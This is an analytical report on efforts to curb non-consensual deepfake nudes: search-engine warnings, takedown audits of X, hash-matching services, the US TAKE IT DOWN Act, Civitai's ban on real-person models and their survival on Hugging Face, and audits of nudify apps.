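More people may accept help when a search engine refuses to show any results. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* describes an experiment on a dark-web search engine that blocked more than 3 million searches for CSAM over 140 days in 2025. The researchers randomly varied the message people saw in place of results. Clicks on a self-help programme rose from 8.73 percent of warnings before the experiment to 15.67 percent during it, according to Protect Children, and messages about harm to children worked best. The rate was much higher than Google's, perhaps because there was nothing else on the page to click. But clicking a link to help doesn't mean someone stopped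 looking for CSAM.

Warnings might deter more people from searching for nudify tools than from searching for CSAM. Nearly everyone who searches for CSAM presumably knows that it is illegal, but many teenagers may not know that making a fake nude of an adult became a crime in Britain in February 2026. Britain's advertisements about booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, seem to have worked partly because many customers had thought the attacks were legal. A search engine could test whether a warning works for nudify tools by showing it to a random half of the people who search for them and comparing how many in each half then click on one.

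## Removing individual images and keeping them down

When a woman gets a fake nude of herself removed from search results, the image becomes harder to find, but it stays on the site that hosts it. To get it deleted, she has to ask that site and every other site with a copy.

Before a victim can ask for an image to be removed, she has to learn that it exists. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes victims finding out from a casual search, from friends, or from strangers online. Some pay a service to keep looking. If the image is in a private group chat, she may never hear of it, or may have no way to report it if she does.

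She then has to find out how to report it. Some sites have a form, some have only an email address, and some have neither. On an American platform she can usually complain under the platform's own rules or send a copyright notice. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) obliges American sites to remove infringing material promptly once the owner gives notice. But copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so she can send a notice for a selfie but not for a picture her former boyfriend took. It is less settled how far copyright covers a fake made from her selfie. The notice must include her full name and address, which X passes on to the person who posted the image.

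A moderator or a program then decides whether the image shows the woman who reported it and whether she consented. If the platform agrees, it deletes the post, but the image file may stay online at its own web address, as happened with some of Grok's pictures on X. Anybody who saved the picture can also upload it again, there or elsewhere, and she has to report it again.

### How many views a removal prevents

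In the simplest case, an image gets v views an hour, each copy stays online for H hours, and people re-upload it r times:

total views = v × H × (1 + r)

Faster removal lowers H, and blocking copies lowers r. But v rarely stays constant, because a post on a social network gets most of its views early. Li and colleagues cite research in which online content peaked within 30 hours and popular hashtags lost attention after 17. If hourly views start at v₀ and halve every h hours, one copy will have this many views after t hours:

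views(t) = v₀ × (h / 0.693) × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

Suppose a fake of a video streamer starts at 10,000 views an hour and the rate halves every 12 hours. She reports it after 12 hours, and the platform deletes it 48 hours later. A fake of another woman is on a gallery page that would get one view an hour for five years if left up. At that rate, the page would take about 20 months to reach 14,300 views, the median for a MrDeepFakes video. She finds the page after six months, and its host also takes 48 hours to delete it.

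| | Fast-spreading post | Gallery page |
|---|---|---|
| Views if nobody removed it | 173,000 | 43,800 |
| Views before the report | 86,600 | 4,380 |
| Views during the 48 hours | 81,200 | 48 |
| Views prevented | 5,400 (3%) | 39,400 (90%) |

Deleting the fast-spreading post within an hour of the report would have prevented 47 percent of its views instead of 3 percent. For the gallery page, the same improvement would prevent 47 views, and finding the page a week sooner would prevent 168. A real post also keeps drawing views for longer than this formula assumes. Even a late removal can help, because an employer can still find the post a year later by searching for the streamer's name, though it may have stopped spreading.

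### Two kinds of report to X

Li and colleagues tested how X handled reports of non-consensual nude images in 2024, before federal law required platforms to remove them. They generated nude pictures of five women who don't exist and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that the pictures didn't resemble any real person. They posted each picture from ten new accounts, for a total of 50 posts. Posing as the women, they reported 25 posts as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement.

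X removed all 25 posts in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking 20.3 hours on average, and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the 25 posts in the nudity group over the next three weeks, and it did not reply to those reports or penalise the accounts.

X handled the copyright reports in batches, removing all the posts of one woman within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals are closer to five independent decisions. That hardly matters when X removed every image reported for copyright and none reported through its nudity form. A more serious concern is that the nudity form called for official identification, which the women in the images didn't have because they weren't real. X might have treated a real victim better. But it never wrote back to ask for proof, although in a preliminary test it had asked for more information when a copyright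 notice was too short.

The most likely explanation is that American law protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post, but not for copyright infringement. "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't," Li told Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*. The audit supports this for X, but it covered no other platform, and its posts averaged only eight views each in three weeks. X may react differently to a fake that millions of people are sharing.

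Copyright notices are much less effective across the rest of the web. A second study by Li, Zhang and colleagues, *A Law of One's Own* (2024), collected 1,564 copyright notices about intimate images and checked every day whether the pages were still up. Hosts had removed only 4 percent of the pages after 48 hours, and 53 percent were still online after 61 days. Nearly all the notices concerned performers' commercial material, and only 50 concerned private images, too few to say much about victims who had never sold intimate images.

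These figures probably make hosts look worse than they are. The notices come from Lumen, a Harvard archive where Google sends the requests it receives, and people often write to Google because the host has already refused. Some hosts may never have received a notice. Even so, the study shows how much material stays up after someone has complained to a search engine.

Nobody seems to have repeated the removal test since the law changed. The closest thing to a newer audit is Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, for which reporters checked 16 platforms three times in the week before the legal deadline of 19 May 2026. Every platform except Apple's App Store had some way to report a fake nude. X had added an option named after the new law, Bluesky accepted reports only from people with an account, and Snap's app had no option that mentioned deepfakes.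 In a separate review, a Cornell student found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the free forms down in search results. None of these checks covered what happens after a victim files a report, and X already had a reporting form in 2024, when it ignored all 25 nudity reports.

### Blocking copies with fingerprints

Hash matching lets a platform catch copies that nobody has reported. Adults can use StopNCII, the British service whose hashes, or fingerprints, Google and Bing also use. People who were under 18 in the picture can use Take It Down, a similar service run by the American centre NCMEC (and separate from the law of the same name). With either service, the victim selects the image on her own phone or computer, and software there calculates the fingerprint without uploading the image. The service passes the fingerprint to participating companies, which have included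 Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Pornhub, and they compare it with what their users upload.

For still images, StopNCII uses PDQ, a method that Meta published in 2019. PDQ shrinks a picture to a small grey square, measures the broad pattern of light and dark, and records it as 256 ones and zeros. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of these digits. Meta suggests treating two pictures as copies if they differ in 31 or fewer.

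Resizing a picture or saving it at lower quality usually changes only a few digits of its hash, so the copy still matches. Cropping out much of the picture can change enough digits that the copy no longer matches. Li and colleagues therefore consider StopNCII only a partial solution, since people can upload edited versions. A platform could catch more of these by accepting up to 50 differing digits instead of 31, but it would also flag more harmless pictures.

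A newly generated image has no fingerprint on file, even if it shows the same woman and comes from the same photograph as a registered one. A different pose or background changes the pattern of light and dark, and so changes the fingerprint. Nudify sites charge so little that an abuser whose upload fails can replace the picture more easily than the victim can register the new one. To register it, she needs a copy, which she may not be able to get if he shares it only in a private group.

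Fingerprints are most useful when people want to spread one particular picture, as often happens with a leaked photograph or a notorious fake. They offer little protection against a classmate who makes a new fake every week. They also don't work on sites that don't compare uploads with the list, and a site that specialises in this material has no reason to make that comparison.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

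The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made removing intimate images a legal duty. Its criminal provisions took effect immediately and cover both real images and synthetic ones ("digital forgeries"). According to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026), publishing a sexually explicit forgery of an identifiable adult without consent is a crime if the image is not a matter of public concern and the publisher either intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Someone who makes a fake of an adult but shows it to nobody does not commit this offence.

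The law's other part has applied since 19 May 2026, after platforms had a year to prepare. Once the person in the image, or somebody acting for her, sends a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove any known identical copies. She doesn't need to own the copyright. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can seek up to $53,088 for each violation, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

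The duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry material from their users, including social networks, messaging services and games. It also applies to any site that regularly publishes non-consensual intimate images, even if the site's operator uploads them all. Email services and internet access providers are exempt.

The duty to remove identical copies only partly addresses re-uploads. An edited copy is arguably not identical, and a copy on another website requires another request. Because the platform has to find the copies within the same 48 hours, the law seems to require a search at the time of the request, not a permanent block on the image. Fingerprints would make a permanent block possible, and Meta told Indicator that it already uses them to stop new copies. But a platform could probably comply with the Act and still let the same image return the following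 month. *The Take It Down Act is US Law* (Branum, 2025) argues more generally that the Act's ambiguous requirements leave companies wide latitude.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Prosecutors have used the Act more visibly than the FTC has. NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) describes the first conviction, of a 37-year-old man who pleaded guilty in April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. Withdrawing any one of them would hardly have slowed him down, but a conviction applies to him whichever tool he uses.

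The Justice Department used the Act's forfeiture powers in June to seize two celebrity-deepfake domains. TechSpot reports that the operators of one site invited complaints from celebrities but questioned why any of them should mind, since almost every other famous woman was on it too. Sending these operators a removal request would presumably have achieved little. The seizure cut off access through the site's usual address to all its images at once, including those of women who didn't know they were on it.

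In the week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman sent letters reminding 15 large technology companies of their obligations. After the deadline, the FTC warned 12 companies that offer nudify tools, also by letter, that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. This is an awkward use of the Act, because a nudify site that publishes no pictures could add a request form and keep generating fake nude images of people.

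The FTC also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore a request or have no process for receiving requests. Its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) recommends that platforms give each request a tracking number and keep the victim informed. The agency continued to publicise the complaint route with a consumer alert in September and a session for librarians in December. It doesn't appear to have sued a platform under the Act by early December 2026.

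### Removing too much or too little

Critics expected the TAKE IT DOWN Act to lead platforms to delete legitimate material. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that the Act has no procedure like the DMCA's, which lets people object when a platform removes their post and may get it restored. The Act also protects platforms that remove legitimate material in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Indicator that this leads to "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries about false reports against transgender people, sex workers who consented to their own images, and political speech. Trump had told Congress that he would use the bill for himself too.

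Victims' advocates fear that platforms will leave too much up. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reports that all the major platforms had set up a process by the deadline, but that outsiders couldn't see how the platforms decided which posts to remove.

Which of these errors is more common may depend on how likely a fine is. Suppose that removing a post costs a platform $50 in staff time and annoyed users. If the FTC imposed the maximum fine every time a platform left up an image it should have removed, it would be cheaper for the platform to remove any post with more than a 0.1 percent chance of being a real violation. If the FTC fined only one such failure in a thousand, removal would be cheaper only when that chance was above 94 percent. A cautious company could therefore delete nearly everything, while one that expects no penalty under the same law deletes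 very little. Pfefferkorn predicts roughly this split, with platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X, facing few consequences while others hurry to comply.

So far, both complaints rest mainly on arguments about incentives rather than counts of wrong decisions. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* calls on companies to include requests under the Act in their transparency reports. The most useful figures would be the number of requests, the share that led to removal, the time taken, and the number of removals the platform later reversed. Without the number of reversals, a high removal rate could mean either that a platform was helping victims or that it was deleting whatever anyone reported.

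### How often images come back

No published study seems to have measured how many removed intimate images reappear. Li told Hindi that the Act leaves victims to search for the images, report them, keep watching, and start again when a picture appears on a new site. Fontana and colleagues summarise a separate interview study in which victims described platforms' reporting processes as opaque, hostile and ineffective. These accounts show that repeat reporting happens and is a burden, but not how often a typical victim has to do it.

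Intimate images can need reporting very often, judging by the copyright archive, which received more than 54,000 notices about them between 2012 and 2024. The notices listed over 85 million web addresses, or nearly 1,600 each. Most of the notices probably came from performers with many videos to protect. A single fake of a private individual would normally have far fewer public copies, since such images rarely spread beyond one thread even on the 4chan request board.

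Even on one platform, removing an image may leave copies of it online. Before their audit of X, Li and colleagues posted duplicate images and sent a copyright notice about only one of them. X left the other online, even when the same account had posted both. The Act now requires platforms to look for such duplicates, and repeating this test would be an easy way to check whether they do.

Faster removal may disappoint a victim whose image keeps returning to the same site. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she takes 30 days to find each copy and somebody uploads a new one eight days after each removal. If the site takes three weeks to act on her report, the image is online 86 percent of the time. Cutting the three weeks to two days lowers that only to 80 percent, because most of the delay comes before she reports the image. If fingerprints then block every second upload, a new copy appears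 after 16 days instead of eight, and the figure falls to 67 percent. Finding each copy in 15 days instead of 30 would help about as much as the fingerprints. A 48-hour limit can do little about repeated uploads whenever finding an image takes much longer than removing it.

When the copy appears on a different site, its removal depends largely on whether that site complies with requests. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied three websites and found no general fall in posting after the House passed the Act. Website A honours no removal requests, Website B generally complies, and threads on the third, a 4chan board, usually disappear before a takedown could take effect. A 48-hour rule therefore adds little on 4chan, and it will do nothing on Website A unless the authorities can reach the operator or the companies that keep the site online.

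Platforms that match fingerprints could supply much of the missing data, because each blocked upload is an attempt to repost a removed image. Without identifying anyone, they could publish how many attempts they block per fingerprint and how long the attempts continue after the first removal. The figures would leave out heavily edited copies and sites that don't take part, but they would provide a minimum re-upload rate.

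## Bans on model hubs and the copies that survive

Fingerprints block copies of one picture, but whoever made it can generate another in a minute. People often made fakes of famous women with an adapter from Civitai, a hub that specialises in image models. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people and deleted at least 50,000 such models. Deleting an adapter should prevent far more images than deleting a picture, unless people can still get the adapter somewhere else.

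### Civitai before the ban

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai between its launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024. These models had been downloaded 14.9 million times, an average of about 433 each. New uploads jumped in August 2024, when the open-weight image model Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Many uploaders said they had needed only 20 photographs of the person, and according to one tutorial, training would take 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Of about 2,000 models the researchers labelled by hand, 96 percent depicted women.

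A second count, based on a "person of interest" label in Civitai's data instead of the celebrity tag, gave almost the same result. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found 33,804 adapters with this label, 15 percent of all the adapters on the site. They asked three language models to identify the people depicted and kept only names that at least two models agreed on, which produced a list of 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group, and adult performers were the second largest among women. The method can't be used to identify people without a public record, so the list would leave out private individuals, such as somebody's former girlfriend.

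Civitai already banned sexual or suggestive images of real people, but the rule covered only pictures on the site, not what an adapter could produce. An uploader could advertise an adapter with clothed portraits, and a visitor could download it and combine it at home with a model trained on pornography. About 15 percent of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", while fewer than 130 were tagged "nude" or "nsfw". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders hinted at the purpose so that they would technically comply with the rule.

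Users could also pay others to make what they wanted. For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer collected 4,847 paid requests from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 323 were for depictions of a real person, and 289 of those were of a woman. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual. Users of the site paid an average of five or six dollars per request, far less than a commissioned video cost on MrDeepFakes. Most requests were for an adapter rather than finished images.

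In August 2024 Civitai banned paid requests for real people, nine months before it banned the models. Ghosh and colleagues still found such requests afterwards, but they don't compare the numbers before and after, so they can't show whether the ban reduced them. Enforcement seems to have been weaker for sexual requests, where it mattered most. Civitai displayed a notice about real people's rights on 86 percent of the non-sexual requests for a real person but on only 58 percent of the sexual ones, though the second figure comes from just 24 cases.

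### Payment companies and a period of notice

Civitai tightened its general content rules on 23 April 2025 and announced the ban on models of real people in May. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also became law in May, so it is hard to tell whether the processors or the laws mattered more. Since 2023, journalists had been reporting on pornographic deepfakes made with Civitai's models, but this had not led to a ban. The payment companies could cut off Civitai's income, and Civitai changed its rules soon after they objected. The journalism may still have been necessary, because payment companies are unlikely to object to content they don't know about.

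Civitai gave uploaders what it called "a short period of time" before it removed their models. Users had already begun to organise on Discord, where hundreds saved models and posted them elsewhere. Some shared software that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches.

Copying had started earlier. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied image models advertised for purposes that hubs prohibit or restrict. They found that a large batch of Civitai models appeared on a separate archive website on 24 April, the day after the first rule change. Civitai's users copied this large collection within a day, whereas the moderators of r/The_Donald took months to build their backup site and persuade members to join it. A copied adapter also works whether or not other users move to the new site.

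Wang and colleagues' term for this, "migration", is misleading because the originals could stay where they were. People also kept uploading new models of this kind to Civitai, with 451 in April and 446 in May. These figures don't show that the rules had no effect, because they seem to cover only models that were still on the site when the researchers collected their data, up to a year later. Any models Civitai had deleted by then would be missing from both months.

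### How many models survived

In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* gave the first estimate of how many deleted models were still available. Wagner and Cetinic had supplied a spreadsheet listing at least 50,000 deleted models and a digital fingerprint of each file. The reporter looked up entries on a website that Civitai's users had built to track copies, and found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face. The copies had generic names, such as "Test model", that revealed nothing about the person depicted.

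This suggests that about 10 percent of the models survived, but the true share is almost certainly higher. The reporter could find only copies that the archivists had recorded, and they were still adding more. The count also leaves out other hubs, private chats and people's own computers. After nearly 15 million downloads, somebody must still have a copy of most of these adapters. (The 50,000 is a minimum too, which could make 10 percent an overestimate, but it would have to be far too low to cancel out all the missing copies.)

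The surviving models may also have been the popular ones. The 100 most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai made up 0.3 percent of the total but had almost 10 percent of the downloads, according to Hawkins and colleagues. If the archivists saved well-known adapters first, as seems likely, 5,000 copies could meet much more than a tenth of the old demand.

Three other percentages are in circulation, and none of them is a survival rate.

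| Finding | Count | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|
| 404 Media, about 10% | Over 5,000 of at least 50,000 | Models of real people that Civitai deleted |
| Wang and colleagues, 40.76% | 9,760 of 23,947 | Listings on eight hubs that are themselves copies |
| Wang and colleagues, 11.99% | 997 of 8,318 | Listings on one archive whose original had gone |
| Cui and colleagues, 63.0% | About 900 of 1,430 | Archived sexual models shared on a 4chan board that had been deleted at source |

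The 23,947 listings in the second row include different versions of the same model and copies on different hubs. All of the archive's 8,318 listings are copies, because the site exists to collect them. On the other seven hubs, only 1,442 of 15,629 listings, or 9 percent, were copies. The 40.76 percent figure therefore mainly reflects the size of one archive, and doesn't show what share of original models had been copied.

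Of the archive's listings, 997 (11.99 percent) had disappeared from their original hub, which was Civitai in every case. The share of banned models that survive would be 997 divided by the total number Civitai had removed, including those nobody copied, but that total isn't known. Some makers may also have withdrawn their own models, which would account for part of the 997.

The study also provides little evidence about models of real people. Wang and colleagues counted a purpose as harmful if any of seven hubs prohibited or restricted it. The largest group, 17,499 listings, offered sexualised poses and similar content, which only three of the seven hubs restrict. There were 9,065 listings that copied protected characters or other intellectual property, and only 935, or 4 percent, were for the likeness of a real person. The researchers searched with 99 keywords, such as "NSFW" and "nudify",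 and would probably have missed an adapter listed only under an actress's name. Most of the models that Civitai deleted in May 2025 were of that type.

Cui and colleagues studied a more relevant set of models, collecting links that users of a 4chan request board had shared in early 2026. The set included 1,451 explicitly sexual models, 864 of which depicted a specific person. Nearly all of the 1,451 came through a single archive, and 63 percent of those had disappeared from their original hub at least once.

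But the sample contained only links that still worked, so it excluded every deleted model with no remaining copy. The same finding could result from a survival rate of 10 percent or 90 percent. Suppose a hub deletes 1,000 models. If 100 of them survive in an archive alongside 59 that the hub never deleted, 63 percent of the working links to the archive lead to deleted models. If 900 survive alongside 529 that the hub never deleted, the share is still 63 percent. People also have more reason to share an archive link when the original is gone, which raises the percentage.

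Unlike the count on Hugging Face, the finding shows that people still circulate deleted models. Somebody had recommended these adapters to a board full of people asking for fake nudes, whereas an adapter that sits unused in an archive does no harm.

### Where the copies are

The archive in the Monet study mostly links to files on other companies' servers. A quarter of its listings (2,099) linked to copies on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced these links to 3,820 files in 942 repositories (folders where Hugging Face stores models) belonging to 424 accounts. A third of the repositories held more than 100 model files each, and two contained the same 9,982 model files.

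These are only the copies behind listings the study classified as harmful, so Hugging Face probably hosts more. Still, the concentration of copies suggests that Hugging Face could disable a large part of the archive by acting against a few hundred accounts. It could also check new uploads against fingerprints of models that Civitai deleted. Fingerprinting suits this purpose better than it suits nude images, because people preserving an adapter have no reason to change the file until a hub starts blocking it. Altered files would then get through, and so would a new adapter trained on the same woman's photographs.

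Hugging Face had not done this on a large scale by the summer of 2025. It did not answer 404 Media's questions. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that a spokeswoman asked people to report violations. After the journalists sent a list of addresses, the company removed some of the models but left others up, along with the accounts of the most prolific uploaders. Many copies evidently lasted, since the archive's links still led to 942 repositories in data that run to May 2026.

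The generic names made moderation harder. Four-fifths of the repositories had no description, and Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report problems. Its rules may also have been unclear. 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people, while Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on content published without the consent of the people it represents. That ban would cover almost every celebrity adapter, whether or not it was sexual.

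### What the ban did remove

Before the ban, someone could type an actress's name into Civitai, look at sample pictures and download an adapter. Searching for her name on Hugging Face would not find the re-uploaded copies. The archivists' website restored the names and sample pictures, so the copies are harder to find mainly for people who haven't heard of the site. The archivists' Discord channel had hundreds of members, compared with Civitai's millions of registered users, but nobody knows how many people use the archive without joining the channel.

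People whose computers were too weak to run the models lost more, because Civitai could generate images on its own servers, whereas a file on Hugging Face is useless to someone who can't run it. Other companies partly replace this service. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 harmful-purpose models available through two services that run models for their customers, and 1,517 of these matched listings in the archive. Most of the 3,930 models were for sexualised poses and similar content.

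The ban cost makers little money, since celebrity models had earned them about $1,500 in tips altogether, or roughly four cents a model. Makers may have cared more about recognition, since Civitai had a leaderboard for people who created celebrity models. They could also already sell elsewhere, and one developer's page on an outside payment site showed more than 3,000 payments for adapters and images.

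The largest effect may be on models that nobody has made yet. At the rate of December 2024, uploaders would have added almost 29,000 celebrity models to Civitai in the following year. An archive can preserve only existing models, and its adapters will become less useful as people move to newer base models that are incompatible with them. Makers could post new adapters on another hub. Hawkins and colleagues counted about 200 deepfake models on Hugging Face in December 2024. Seven months later there were over 5,000, but the difference consists largely of old models from Civitai, and the first count left out rarely used ones. Nobody has published a count, across all hubs, of adapters trained after May 2025, which would show whether production had fallen or moved.

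A comparison of downloads before and after the ban is also missing. Celebrity models on Civitai averaged about 570,000 downloads a month up to the end of 2024, but there is no comparable figure for the copies. To account for all of those downloads, 5,000 copies would need to average about 115 a month each. That isn't impossible, since the deepfake models already on Hugging Face in December 2024 averaged almost 400 a month. However, people could find those models by name, and Hawkins and colleagues had excluded any with fewer than 10 downloads.

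The archive's own download counts would be misleading. In the Monet study, they average about 23,000 per listing, roughly fifteen times the Civitai average of 1,500. The archive's most downloaded model, with 19 million, appears to be a copy from another hub, so its count was probably copied along with the rest of the page. Hugging Face's monthly download counts for the models it hosts would be a better source. A researcher could begin with the 942 repositories, though a single count for a folder with hundreds of adapters wouldn't show which ones people wanted.

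404 Media predicted in May 2025 that the ban would hamper the production of non-consensual pornography "at least temporarily". This is plausible because the ban made adapters harder to find and use, but without data on downloads or new uploads, there is no way to tell how much it hampered production or for how long.

### Nudify tools that run on Hugging Face

Hugging Face also lets people run models in a browser through small, user-built apps called Spaces. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for AI Forensics, examined how easily these apps produce fake nudes. In June 2026 the researchers collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and used a language model to read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 percent of these checked their output, and none checked the user's request or photograph. The researchers then gave the models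 behind nine leading image-editing Spaces one short, undisguised instruction to undress an AI-generated woman, and seven did so.

To find out what people use such apps for, they built image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model classified 73 percent of them as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 percent were to undress or sexualise the person in an uploaded picture, and 6.7 percent, or about 50, targeted a minor.

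Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73 percent as a minimum because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. It could also be too high, because they counted requests rather than people, and someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again. If people who wanted nudes tried more often than people who wanted new backgrounds, the sexual share would be inflated. People refused by other image editors might also be more likely to try an unfamiliar one. Even if the true share were half as large, more than a third of the requests would be sexual.

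The audit doesn't show that Civitai's users moved to Spaces. Only 3.6 percent of the requests involved a recognisable person, whereas most of Civitai's adapters depicted people with a public profile. An image editor needs one photograph and no adapter, so deleting every celebrity model from every hub would hardly affect it. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the unfamiliar faces belonged to real people, but if most did, the women at risk from these tools are a different group from those Civitai's ban was likely to help.

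Two days after AI Forensics published the audit, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. In the letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she cited WIRED's account of the company's response. Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools adopt and said it was working on the problem, but that filtering requests or scanning output across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Hassan asked whether the company had tried to do this, and what review a Space goes through before the public can use it. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's children's commissioner referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator and the police service for reporting illegal content.

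The company's objection has some force because each Space runs its author's code, so there may be no single point at which Hugging Face could inspect every request. But the company could test the apps themselves. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically checks whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate imagery. When the researchers ran it on Hugging Face, it found Spaces that can. Daffalla and colleagues had already shown with two test pictures that a similar check works for face-swap apps. A hub could run such a test before a Space opens and repeat it whenever the author changes the code.

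### Checking models before publication

Cui and colleagues found that people still shared many deleted models, and concluded that hubs should concentrate on preventing publication. The copying of April 2025 supports that conclusion. If users can save a large part of a collection within a day of a rule change, a hub that deletes models after complaints will usually be too late to recall them. If a hub rejects an adapter at upload, its maker still has the file, but nobody else has downloaded it.

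Civitai had some success with an early check of this kind. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for AI-generated CSAM and removing another five to ten models a month, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed for photorealistic images of minors. However, they looked at names and descriptions, and a model's file can contain more evidence. Wagner and Cetinic read the training captions stored inside popular models. Of the roughly 11,000 models whose captions they could extract, 5.6 percent had captions with terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors, often in the style of Japanese comics. A hub could search for such terms automatically at upload, without generating anything illegal.

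Adapters of adults are harder to judge. A program can look for a celebrity's name, but uploaders can easily leave it out, as they did with copies on Hugging Face. A hub could generate a few portraits with each adapter and compare the faces with those of famous people, but this would not identify private individuals or establish whether the person depicted had consented. Four of the paid requests on Civitai supposedly depicted the buyer or the buyer's spouse, and the site had no way to check.

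Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring uploaders to provide evidence of consent. Someone who wants an adapter of his own face could do this easily, but most makers of celebrity adapters could not. The requirement would also block some lawful uses, such as satire. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, who would presumably not consent to being satirized. A hub could exempt politicians, but it would then have to decide who qualifies and whether to allow sexual satire.

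How many lawful models a screen would delay depends mainly on how many models it checks. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a hub has 50,000 image models, of which 5,000 depict real people without consent. A program that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest would flag 4,500 correctly and 900 by mistake. If the same program checked all 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, most of which can't make images, it would wrongly flag about 58,000. Checking only models that generate pictures or video would avoid most of these mistakes.

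The hub could narrow the check further by focusing on the busiest uploaders. Just 2,804 people had posted all the celebrity models on Civitai, including one who had posted 975. Reviewing an account only after its first few adapters would exempt most occasional uploaders, though a determined uploader could avoid review by using several accounts.

Wang and colleagues want hubs to share lists of the models they remove, so that a ban on one hub applies on all of them. This would have stopped many of the re-uploads to Hugging Face. But if the lists covered everything that any hub prohibits, the strictest hub would in effect set the rules for the rest, and models that make erotic drawings of invented adults could be removed along with those that make deepfakes of real women. A list limited to models that depict real people or produce sexual content involving children would target the worst harms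 and be easier to defend.

Such an arrangement can't bind a hub that refuses to join. The archive in the Monet study publishes no content policy, but it depends on other companies to store many of its files. Kamachee and colleagues also found that a small number of hubs, including Civitai, distribute most variants of the models behind sexual AI videos. If those hubs rejected a new adapter, its maker could still post it on an obscure site, but fewer people would find it and save a copy in the first days.

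## What the evidence predicts for restrictions on open-weight models

Civitai and Hugging Face can reject an adapter, but the developer of the base model has already determined how much the adapter needs to add. If the base model can generate naked bodies, the adapter only has to add a woman's face. Otherwise, someone has to train the model to generate both the body and the face. Before release, a developer can filter sexual images out of the training data, train the finished model to resist modification, or delay or withhold the weights. After release, the developer and the hubs can only remove the copies they control.

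| Restriction | What a user could turn to | Skill | Money | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | An older unfiltered model, or an adapter that restores the ability | Some for whoever makes the adapter, little for everyone else | A few dollars of computing for the maker | An older model is worse; a restored ability may be patchy |
| Resistance to modification | The same | More for the maker, no more for everyone else | Probably tens of dollars for the maker | The same |
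| Delaying or withholding release | An older open model, a rival's model, or a hosted service with weak rules | No more than before | Nothing, or a subscription | Months to a year behind |
| Removing a released model | A saved copy | Knowing where to look | Nothing | Identical |

Most users never face the obstacles in the first two rows, because one skilled person removes a safeguard and shares the result, and others download it or use a nudify site built on it. Safeguards in a model should therefore work much better when hubs also reject the altered versions.

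### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI apparently changed its policy on training with sexual images twice within a year, which makes its models the best natural experiment on filtering training data. It trained the Stable Diffusion 1.x models, released from August to October 2022, on loosely filtered web images that included pornography. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released that November, it removed adult content from the training data, and users complained. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that the company probably resumed training on sexual images for SDXL, released in July 2023, although SDXL's technical report gives no details.

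They searched Civitai for images matching three sexual terms, and counted the models that users had built on each generation.

| | 1.x | 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results for sexual images | Over 179,345 | 128 | Over 300,000 |
| Models tagged as sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual models per 100 other models | 49 | 20 | 69 |
| Other models (calculated from the two rows above) | About 76,000 | About 930 | About 28,000 |

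Civitai displays at most 100,000 results per search, so the totals for 1.x and SDXL are minimums. SDXL apparently reached the limit for all three terms.

On one reading, filtering sexual content out of the training data worked very well. Hardly anyone used Stable Diffusion 2.x to make sexual images, and some Reddit users said people had abandoned it because of the filtering. Sexual images returned with SDXL, whose training data apparently included sexual content again.

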